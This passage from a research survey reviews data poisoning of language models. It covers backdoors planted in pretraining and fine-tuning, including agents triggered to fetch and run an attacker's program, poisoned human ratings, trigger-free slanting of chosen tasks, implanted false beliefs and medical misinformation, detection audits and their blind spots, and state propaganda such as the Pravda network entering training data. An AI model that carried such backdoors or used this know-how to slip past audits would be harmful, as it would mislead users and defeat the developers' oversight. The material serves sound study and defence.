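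The third backdoor was meant to switch off the model's safety training, and it did not survive. Poisoned chatbots gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones, but they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Some trace of the poison therefore remained, and the researchers think a more capable model might have learned to comply. Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found backdoors that persisted through safety training, but Hubinger's team fine-tuned the behaviour directly into a finished model with a large amount of poison, which is easier than planting poison on the web.

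In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues tried to remove their language switch by training on up to 2,000 German questions answered in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test favored the defender because the researchers knew what they had planted and chose training examples to counter it.

No one seems to have repeated the 250-document experiment on larger models. In the closest newer work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour, running a command that fetches and executes the attacker's program, was considerably more harmful than gibberish.

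With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the backdoor survived every stage of post-training. One trigger was a meaningless string, and the other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command. The file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower. When the attackers wrote the documents in another style, the same amount of poison gave 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

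All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models really were more vulnerable, at least up to 4 billion parameters. But producing this behaviour took far more poison than producing gibberish did. The table compares the amounts in tokens because the planted documents varied in length between experiments.

| Planted behaviour | Planted tokens | Clean post-training | Result with the trigger |
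|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 of 260 billion | No | Worked in the 13-billion model |
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 million of 100 billion | Yes | Clearly persisted |
| Compliance with refused requests (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 million of 100 billion | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Harmful command, meaningless string (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 of 100 billion | Yes | 1.4% of prompts |
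| Harmful command, meaningless string (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million of 100 billion | Yes | 10.5% of prompts |

The fourth row is the most useful for interpreting the 250-document result. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents, which together contained slightly more text than the 250 that produced gibberish. Even with 32 attempts at each prompt, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The exact percentage means little because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that more complex behaviours need more poison, at least to survive post-training.

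### Poisoned fine-tuning data

According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to give chosen words and phrases a negative slant in an older language model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of refusals and 20,000 ordinary ones. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

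An attacker can change a model's behaviour on one kind of task by poisoning training examples for another. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers fine-tune them on examples of such reasoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that plants reasoning patterns in these examples so that the patterns carry over to a different kind of task. The attack's success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable.

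Poisoning can also act whenever the user asks for a certain kind of task, without any trigger phrase. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PoisonForge*. They added 10 poisoned examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title, to 1,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples from 20 other tasks. Each poisoned poem mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a year, an animal, a place or a famous person. The aim was for the model to include such a mention in poems it wrote for users and to behave normally on everything else.

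The tests covered 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In their most vulnerable configurations, 11 of the models included the planted content in more than 70% of their poems. The highest rate was 91.5%, and the twelfth model, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, so people would get little warning from using the models for other tasks or running routine capability tests.

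The attack was usually weaker than in the worst case. Across all configurations, its success rate averaged 38.8% for poems and 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing tasks. Mentioning the planted item five times in each poisoned example, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate, and longer outputs were harder to poison. Model size had no clear effect, unlike in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

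The training method made the largest difference. Most of the *PoisonForge* results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when all the parameters were trained. The researchers think that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence while full training spreads it out. If this holds more widely, a small company that uses LoRA to adapt an open model with a dataset from the internet is at much greater risk than a developer that trains the whole model. The models also went through all the data, including the poisoned examples, six times.

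The models seem to have learned more than a fixed phrase. When the planted content was any year from a list of 56, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years. The models then used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the mentions were of years absent from those examples. With famous people, they mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. A model can apparently generalise from ten examples when the category is simple enough, so blocking only the planted words would be a poor defence.

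### Poisoned ratings

Attackers can also poison human feedback. Developers often use people's ratings of answers to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) that an attacker who corrupts these ratings can plant a backdoor that makes the finished chatbot comply with harmful requests. This attack requires access to the rating data, whereas the attack by Hillel and colleagues through thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes requires only a user account.

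*PoisonBench* (2024), by Fu and colleagues, is a benchmark that tests backdoors planted during preference learning, including direct preference optimization. Souly and colleagues say it further demonstrates that such attacks are feasible. They also note that this earlier research often reported the share of poisoned examples without the number, and did not examine how success changes with the amount of clean data. It is therefore hard to say whether the number of poisoned examples needed is also nearly constant when the attack targets ratings.

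*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* examines how poison at one training stage interacts with the next. The researchers poisoned the ratings by taking ordinary pairs of responses and swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels whenever the prompt contained the trigger. When the ratings were clean, direct preference optimization disabled the backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues found that the same method had almost no effect on their harmful command.

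The difference may lie in what post-training teaches. Preference data on safety rewards refusing harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. Similarly, the language switch nearly disappeared once Souly and colleagues trained against answering in German. But the safety data contains nothing about the command that Hu and colleagues planted. If this explanation is right, post-training protects well against behaviours that developers already try to prevent and poorly against those they haven't thought of, which would probably include a slight preference for one brand of kettle.

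### Why a topic or task suits covert promotion

A meaningless trigger is of little use to someone who wants to influence the public, because users won't type it. The attacker could place the trigger on web pages that a chatbot reads while answering, but that takes extra effort and leaves evidence. If the behaviour is tied to a topic or task instead, users activate it with their ordinary requests. For example, a company could poison a model so that it recommends the company's kettle whenever someone asks for wedding present ideas.

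Targeting a single phrase or task also makes the poisoning harder to detect. The model gives sound advice about everything else, so testers who sample widely see very few slanted answers. Each slanted answer also looks reasonable on its own. A kettle is a good wedding present, so a user who gets that suggestion has no reason to complain, as they would if the model produced gibberish. Only someone who compared many answers with those of a clean model would notice that the kettle came up too often.

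The same approach could be used for political ends. An attacker might leave the answers to direct questions about the Harlan Bridge unchanged, since journalists would check those, and have the model mention the failed inspection only when people ask for the best route to work. The *PoisonForge* results make this plausible, but they come from poems and stories, where almost any detail fits. The experiments did not test whether ten examples could plant a recommendation or a false claim in factual answers.

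The influence could also spread to other models. Sun, Suri and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 25 poisoned examples biased a model, and a second model trained on the first one's answers was even more biased. Developers often train small models this way to save money.

A more ambitious attacker might want a model with a hidden loyalty to a person, company or government. Some researchers argue that poisoned pretraining data could prepare for this by teaching the model who or what the target of that loyalty is and how a loyal agent behaves, so that later poisoning would need fewer and less suspicious examples, but this has not been tested.

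### Searching a model for the poisoned task

Most methods for finding backdoors try to reconstruct the trigger phrase, which doesn't work when there isn't one. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) proposes an audit for poisoning tied to a task. The audit compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, and needs only their outputs and some of their next-token probabilities.

The audit has two stages. The first runs the base and fine-tuned models on prompts from 141 candidate tasks and keeps the three tasks where their predictions differ most. A large difference doesn't prove poisoning, because fine-tuning on clean data also changes predictions. The second stage therefore collects many responses to those three tasks from both models and looks for words or short phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. If one appears in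 at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the audit reports that model as poisoned.

The researchers tried this on 216 poisoned models from two families and found that detection improved with the strength of the attack, with few false alarms on clean models. But many attacks worth making would fall below the detection threshold. The average success rate for poems in *PoisonForge* was 38.8%, and a company would presumably benefit if a chatbot named its kettle in a third of answers about wedding presents. An auditor could lower the threshold at the risk of more false alarms.

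The audit also relies on repeated wording, so it could miss a slant that the model expresses differently each time, such as faint praise for every rival product. It works only if the poisoned task is among the candidates and the base model doesn't already show the planted behaviour. If the attacker's text was in the pretraining data, both models could contain the same planted preference, and comparing them would show little or no difference.

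## Poisoning that changes what a model tells everyone

Belief manipulation is the form of data poisoning closest to disinformation. It needs no trigger and affects every user who asks about the subject. It is harder to measure than a backdoor because an unpoisoned model sometimes gives the false answer too.

### Measuring a preference between two answers

Researchers often speak of a model's "beliefs". Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, use the word narrowly, for a learned preference between two competing answers. The usual measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

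*D* = log P(true answer | question) − log P(planted answer | question)

Here P(answer | question) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that question. *D* is positive when the true answer is more probable than the planted one, and negative when it is less probable.

Suppose a tester asks a clean model about the Harlan Bridge's last inspection, and the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.60 and "failed" 0.15, with the rest going to other wordings. Using natural logarithms, *D* = log(0.60 / 0.15) = log 4 = 1.39. The poisoned model gives "passed" 0.20 and "failed" 0.40, so *D* = log(0.20 / 0.40) = log 0.5 = −0.69. The planted text has lowered *D* by 2.08, shifting the odds from 4:1 in favor of the truth to 2:1 in favor of the falsehood.

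The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers are less likely just because they are longer. Researchers therefore tend to compare answers of similar length, such as one sentence with two brand names swapped.

Most experiments then count how often the planted answer wins and report the shift from a clean model in percentage points. This measure is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of *D*. A fall from 5 to 0.1 leaves the count unchanged, while a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 changes it. The comparison also allows only two answers, whereas a real chatbot can say that it doesn't know or that both brands have merits. A shift of 20 points therefore doesn't mean that 20% more users would read the planted claim.

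### False claims that survived post-training

Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether the gibberish backdoor survived post-training, also tested belief manipulation. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas or California has the larger area. They picked which product to favour at random, but always favoured the wrong answer to the factual comparisons. They used GPT-4o to write 50 questions about each pair, with an answer for each side. For each pair, they planted 40 questions as conversations in which a chatbot gives the favoured answer, and kept the other 10 for testing.

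As with the backdoors, the planted text made up 0.1% of training tokens. Those 100 million tokens came from only 4,000 distinct conversations, so the models must have trained on each one hundreds of times. After the same clean post-training, poisoned models of every size up to 7 billion parameters still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The increase was at most 25 percentage points and had no clear relation to model size.

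The finished chatbots could also make up support for a planted claim. When asked about the two states, a 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave areas for both. Its figure for Texas was less than half the real one.

The researchers tested changes to a model's beliefs only with 0.1% of training tokens poisoned. They tried lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor, so this research doesn't show that 0.001% is enough to change beliefs, as people sometimes claim. Their models were also presumably easier to mislead about a subject like Texas than the full Olmo models of the time, because they had trained on about 5% as much data and learned less. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the full model.

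### Brand preferences that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment at three poison rates and measured the effect before and after fine-tuning. They planted a preference for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and trained separate models for each preference. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, planted 40 of them, and tested the models on the other 20. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned it on clean chat and safety examples from Dolci, the collection made for *Olmo 3*.

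The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models favoured the planted brand than clean models of the same size did, averaged over the three pairs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 0.001% planted: before → after fine-tuning | 0.1% planted: before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 → 1.8 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 → 3.1 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
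| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 → 4.2 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 → 1.5 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the shift levelled off at about 20 points. In the largest model, poisoning 0.01% of tokens produced a shift of 18.7 points, and ten times as much poison barely increased it.

When 0.001% of the training text was planted, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models trained on more text, so they also trained on more planted text (520,000 tokens in the largest, compared with 26,000 in the smallest). The number of planted tokens seems to predict the shift better than their share does. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 with 284,000, although the share was ten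 times higher in the smaller model. The fit is only rough, since the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest model shifted by 11.2 with 520,000.

This is some evidence that changing beliefs could take a nearly constant number of documents, as was found for backdoors, at least where other text doesn't strongly favor either side. If so, changing a large model's brand preferences would take fewer comments than a fixed poison rate suggests. The 520,000 tokens are about 10,000 comments, while a fixed rate of 0.001% would require 1.2 million comments for *Olmo 3*.

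But fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and a larger share of it in larger models. With 0.1% of tokens planted, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, compared with 14% (2.6 of 19.0 points) in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Differences this small may be partly chance. In the 709-million-parameter model, for example, the remaining shift was 2.7 points with 0.01% of tokens planted and 0.9 points with ten times as many.

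### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what "persistent" means. Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if they can still measure it after post-training, while Graf and colleagues report how much of the original shift remains. A shift that falls from 19.0 points to 2.6 may be persistent by the first standard and mostly gone by the second. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the shift before post-training, so there is no way to calculate how much of it post-training removed.

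Still, some of the shifts that Zhang and colleagues found in finished chatbots were apparently much larger than 2.6 points. More planted text per claim can't be the reason, because they divided 100 million planted tokens among 100 pairs, or about one million each, whereas Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on 52 million planted tokens about a single pair. Model size doesn't explain it either, since Graf and colleagues found that the effect persisted less in larger models, and Zhang and colleagues used even larger ones.

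The format of the planted text may explain more. Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation formats of five chatbots, but not the format their own models would later use. A model that has learned the same claim in five formats is probably more likely to repeat it in a sixth. Graf and colleagues used one simple format at a time. When they removed all signs of a conversation, the planted text worked about as well before fine-tuning, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter model the effect disappeared afterwards.

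The fine-tuning data also differed. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, two older public collections. Graf and colleagues used the newer Dolci and trained on it twice, so their fine-tuning may have been heavier. Zhang and colleagues also added preference training, but that should have weakened the planted claims further. No one seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation is tentative.

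The results of Graf and colleagues also suggest that post-training can remove behaviours that its examples don't directly oppose. Few chat examples can have been about Citroen and Renault, yet most of the preference disappeared. Perhaps the model learns from the examples to compare things even-handedly in general. That would protect users against slanted product advice, but it might do little against a planted statement about a bridge inspection, because a question about a plain fact doesn't call for a balanced answer.

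### Medical misinformation

Medicine is a harder test than car brands because the planted claims are false and could hurt people. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of their *Nature Medicine* article by AHRQ, a US health research agency. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 generated articles containing vaccine misinformation, Futurism reported in *Poison the AI Well*.

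At that dose, harmful completions of adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a survey of obstacles to using LLMs in medicine. TechSpot reported that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at 0.001%, but that figure is a total, not an increase over a clean model. It also reported that models became more likely to give harmful answers on medical subjects the planted text had not targeted. Testers who check only the targeted claims could therefore underestimate the damage.

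Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models also failed to detect the poisoning, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research team works. A benchmark averages the results of many questions into one score, which can easily hide a small rise in harmful answers on some subjects.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This estimate keeps the poison rate at 0.001%, so it assumes that the effect depends on the share of planted text. If the effect depends more on the amount, as Graf and colleagues' results suggest for brands, the true number could be lower. But those results also suggest that much of the effect could disappear in post-training. The 4.8% comes from prompt completions, so it is closer to a measurement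 of a pretrained model than of a finished chatbot.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks medical claims in a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the established relationships between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The program flags claims it can't match to the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flagged content that is harmful, so these two figures imply that about a fifth of the flagged content was harmless.

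This approach is better than filtering the training data in that a developer can add it to a finished model without knowing what anyone planted. But it works only where a trusted database on the subject exists, as in medicine.

### Changing facts a model has already learned

Churina and colleagues studied the effect of planted text that contradicts facts a model has already learned. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as developers do to update a model. The new training data was a set of short texts about 52 facts, written in the styles of news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic papers. Some of the texts gave a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal or "ball" for what hockey players hit.

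The researchers varied the share of false texts from 10% to 100%. The new data contained only texts about the chosen facts, so these percentages are not comparable with the poison rates in the earlier experiments. The setup more closely resembles a data void.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the planted answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were, with a maximum of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which is too high for the lower end. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed between about 25% and 35%, so as the falsehoods increased, the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than becoming much less definite.

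With equal numbers of true and false texts, the models gave the planted answer in at most a third of cases, presumably because their original training still favoured the truth. Models would lack this protection on a subject that is new to them, so false texts that make up half of the total might have more effect there.

Models favoured the truth for a long stretch of training, then switched abruptly to favouring the falsehood. When all the texts were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or fewer than 80 texts per fact at four texts per step. Some of the abruptness may come from the measure, since the count changes only when *D* crosses zero, even if *D* moves smoothly. Either way, a developer who tests a model occasionally during an update could see nothing wrong until shortly before the answers change.

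The change was also partly reversible. While a poisoned model processed a question, Churina and colleagues replaced the internal values at one layer with those from a clean copy. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in the later layers, and less well the more strongly a model favoured the falsehood. The method has little use as a repair, because anyone with a clean copy could use that instead, but it suggests that the planted text had left much of the model's earlier processing intact.

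Planted claims carried over only partly to another language. The researchers trained the models on English texts and then asked the same questions in Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages, but in Russian the models more often gave an unclear answer than the planted one.

This experiment overstates what an attacker could achieve through the public web, because a real update would contain much other text. The training also sharply lowered the models' scores on a test of common-sense reasoning, whereas the same kind of training without falsehoods lowered them only slightly. When the researchers asked the models to justify a planted answer, models from early in the training gave coherent but false reasons, such as that helium has four protons. Models from later in the training kept the false answer but often produced repetitive fragments instead of reasons. The researchers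 did no post-training, so the results can't show how much would persist in a chatbot.

### Repeating a claim and relying on it

A model may repeat a planted claim when asked about it directly but ignore it everywhere else, or drop it at the first objection. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models hold false claims. The paper examined whether developers could, for safety purposes, deliberately change what a model believes, but the same tests would help assess the damage from poisoning.

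The researchers wrote 24 false claims in four groups. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false reports of earlier events, technical errors that sound plausible, or claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. For comparison, they gave the unchanged model instructions designed to convince it of the claim, and they also tried a method that directly edits a model's parameters.

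In several tests, the prompts did not include the false claim. In one case, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to believe that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. It used the false temperature in all three. A chatbot that had learned the false claim about the Harlan Bridge could likewise send a lorry driver on a detour without saying why. The driver would never see the claim and so could not check it.

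The instructed model also did well on these tests, but it often abandoned the claim when challenged. The researchers told both models that their beliefs might be false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The fine-tuned model mostly kept the claim and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent, citing details from its training documents. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, longer reasoning made almost no difference. When the model considered both temperatures, it still chose the false one.

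The researchers also examined the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read those numbers, to tell true statements from false ones. After fine-tuning, the probes mostly classified the planted claims as true and the real facts as false. A stricter probe, trained to find planted falsehoods in a smaller model, still caught most of them, but it missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For the most plausible claims, looking inside the model may not reveal that anything is wrong. When a probe does find a difference, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim, because the probe may be detecting a quirk of the generated documents.

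Claims that contradicted basic science did not hold up as well. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it an error when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text. A single direct question would not have revealed this inconsistency, so an evaluation needs several kinds of question about each claim.

No outsider could create the conditions behind these results by posting on the web. Half the fine-tuning documents supported one false claim, and there was no later training to weaken its effect. The results show how deeply a model can absorb a falsehood, but not how likely public text is to cause this.

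### What decides the effect

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents and found that models usually began to accept false claims somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. When they asked directly about a plausible claim, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large, varied one. Variety mattered more for whether the model applied the claim to related questions.

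Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information in the prompt. The models' answers favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible version could reverse this. In training, the source may matter even less. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims in their documents to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and found no clear difference. Earlier research suggested that models learn to give more weight to documents that look reliable, so this result may depend on the setting. But a developer can't assume that a model will discount a falsehood just because it comes from an obscure website.

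Consistency seems to matter more than realism. When Slocum and colleagues revised low-quality documents to agree with each other and support the claim more directly, the effect grew substantially. Making the documents look more realistic made much less difference.

Churina and colleagues' results support the idea that true text on a subject offsets planted text, which would let people outside AI companies help by publishing accurate text. If the only pages about the Harlan Bridge's inspection were 90 planted ones and 10 accurate ones, a few dozen more accurate pages would change the balance considerably.

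The evidence on prior knowledge is mixed. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the best predictor of success was the probability that the model already assigned to the false answer. Plausible claims were easy to implant, while absurd ones needed more documents and stayed fragile. Churina and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, with larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones. The planted answers to common questions may have been easier to learn because they were familiar words such as "ball" and "tiger". Still, being well known did not protect a fact when all the new text contradicted it.

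Post-training is the factor with the least evidence for commercial chatbots. Only Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues measured planted claims in both finished poisoned models and finished clean ones, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. The timing of the poison may matter as much as its amount. A claim planted in pretraining has to survive all later training, while one added in a late update, as in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, may reach users without any further training.

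## State propaganda already present in training data

Researchers who plant false claims in an experiment know how much text they planted and can compare the result with a clean baseline. Nobody has such a baseline for the propaganda that governments already publish on the web. There is good evidence that training sets contain this propaganda and that it can change a model's answers, but much weaker evidence that anyone has deliberately changed a commercial model this way.

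### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign information operations, first brought it to public notice in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The agency counted at least 193 sites in a wider network and found that they produced nothing original. The Pravda sites are the part of that network aimed mainly at foreign countries. They copy text from Russian news outlets and pro-Russian Telegram channels and translate it automatically. In *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) linked the earliest sites to a digital agency in Russian-occupied Crimea.

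News reports, such as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), often say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. This figure is an extrapolation from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The Washington group, which studies disinformation, counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published over 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the average of 213.4 per site up to the whole network and a full year.

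One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in that sample. The sample also missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the other ten together. So in early 2025 the network was probably publishing faster than the estimate implies, but this is weak evidence about 2024. According to DFRLab's *the pravda network*, a dashboard built with the Finnish company Check First, the network has published more than 3.7 million articles. If that was a running total, 3.6 million for 2024 alone would leave very few articles for the other years.

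Output also changes over time. The German public broadcaster NDR found over 800,000 articles from three years on the German site, an average of about 730 a day, but only 100 a day on average in June 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. Many articles are translations or copies of each other, so the network has much less distinct content than the totals suggest.

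### Evidence that the network targets machines

Few people read these sites. The American Sunlight Project found that the site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, the scrolling often broke, and the automatic translation made obvious mistakes.

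The group concluded that the most likely audience was automated programs, including those that collect training data. It coined the term LLM grooming for the technique, which it distinguished from ordinary search engine optimisation by the intent to make models repeat a narrative. It also noted that the Pravda sites started in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

This inference is reasonable but not strong. Most of the same facts would fit an operation trying to rank well in search engines, or one producing as many pages as possible without caring who read them. The American Sunlight Project itself says the motive could also be to saturate the web or to expose people to the same claim in several places. The timing isn't decisive either, because VIGINUM found that the wider network changed direction the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine months before ChatGPT was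 released.

The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on AI training. So people in Moscow had thought about influencing AI training, but that doesn't establish what the Pravda network's operators wanted.

The evidence of intent is better for a different operator, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked company files containing plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, meant to shape people's understanding of politics and chatbots' answers about it. One plan, for Germany, called for 200,000 web pages and for "training" six AI platforms every month on edited articles. European officials and researchers consider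 the files genuine, and the reporters confirmed that 42 websites shown in screenshots had existed. But the files mostly describe plans, and a contractor has an incentive to promise more than it can deliver.

Russia is not the only country involved. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, reported on an Israel-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will draw on them.

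The Pravda network's operators probably want machines to read their pages, but it is still unclear whether they are targeting training data or mainly search engines.

### What Common Crawl saved

Propaganda pages can only affect training if crawlers save them. In April 2026 DFRLab published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of state-linked propaganda in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to copy.

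This is fast growth from almost nothing, but 40,000 pages is still very few when each crawl covers roughly 2 billion. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, about 3.8% of saved documents remained after filtering and removal of copies. At that rate, about 1,500 of the Pravda pages would remain, and probably fewer because the network duplicates so much.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues had to fine-tune a model on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single claim to change what it treated as true. The Pravda pages cover many subjects. DFRLab predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew future models on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. That prediction goes well beyond the audit's evidence, though it is more plausible for narrow claims that hardly anyone else writes about.

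DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had trained on this kind of material by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it continued with the actual text. If the continuation is long and nearly exact, the model has almost certainly seen the text before. The test works best on a base model, one that has not yet been post-trained, because a chatbot tends to answer a passage rather than continue it. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023.

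| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda site | 37 articles, later about 40,000 | Not testable, because most of the content is newer than the model |
| An RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
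| News sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without article text | Nothing reproduced |
| A press release from Chinese state television, carried by Glassbridge sites | Full text | Reproduced almost word for word |

The text of the Glassbridge news sites didn't get into Common Crawl because of how the pages were built. They load their text with code that Common Crawl doesn't run, as do the advertisements that Graf and colleagues examined.

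### What the completion test can and can't establish

A failed completion is weak evidence that a text was absent from training. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) tested their own model on 965 documents they knew were in its training data. They gave the model the first half of each document and compared its continuation with the second half. Only 51 continuations overlapped substantially with the original, and most of those were code or translations. So developers may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, or Llama may have been trained on them without memorising any. The test can't be used to determine which happened, and a model can learn a claim without being able to reproduce the article it came from.

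When a model completes a text correctly, that doesn't show how the text got into its training data. Other sites copy RT's articles, and press releases are written for many sites to publish. Both texts presumably appeared several times in Llama's training data, but not necessarily from the pages that DFRLab found.

Continuing an article also isn't evidence that the model accepts its claim. Base models learn to continue familiar articles, and the same model might continue a well-known fact-check of the story just as faithfully. To measure influence, DFRLab would have needed a clean baseline. Audits of finished chatbots don't fill this gap, because many of them search the web. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) attributed the differences it found mainly to retrieval.

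### Chinese state media, from the dataset to the chatbot

Researchers have traced the effects of state media much further for China. Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both kinds state-coordinated media.

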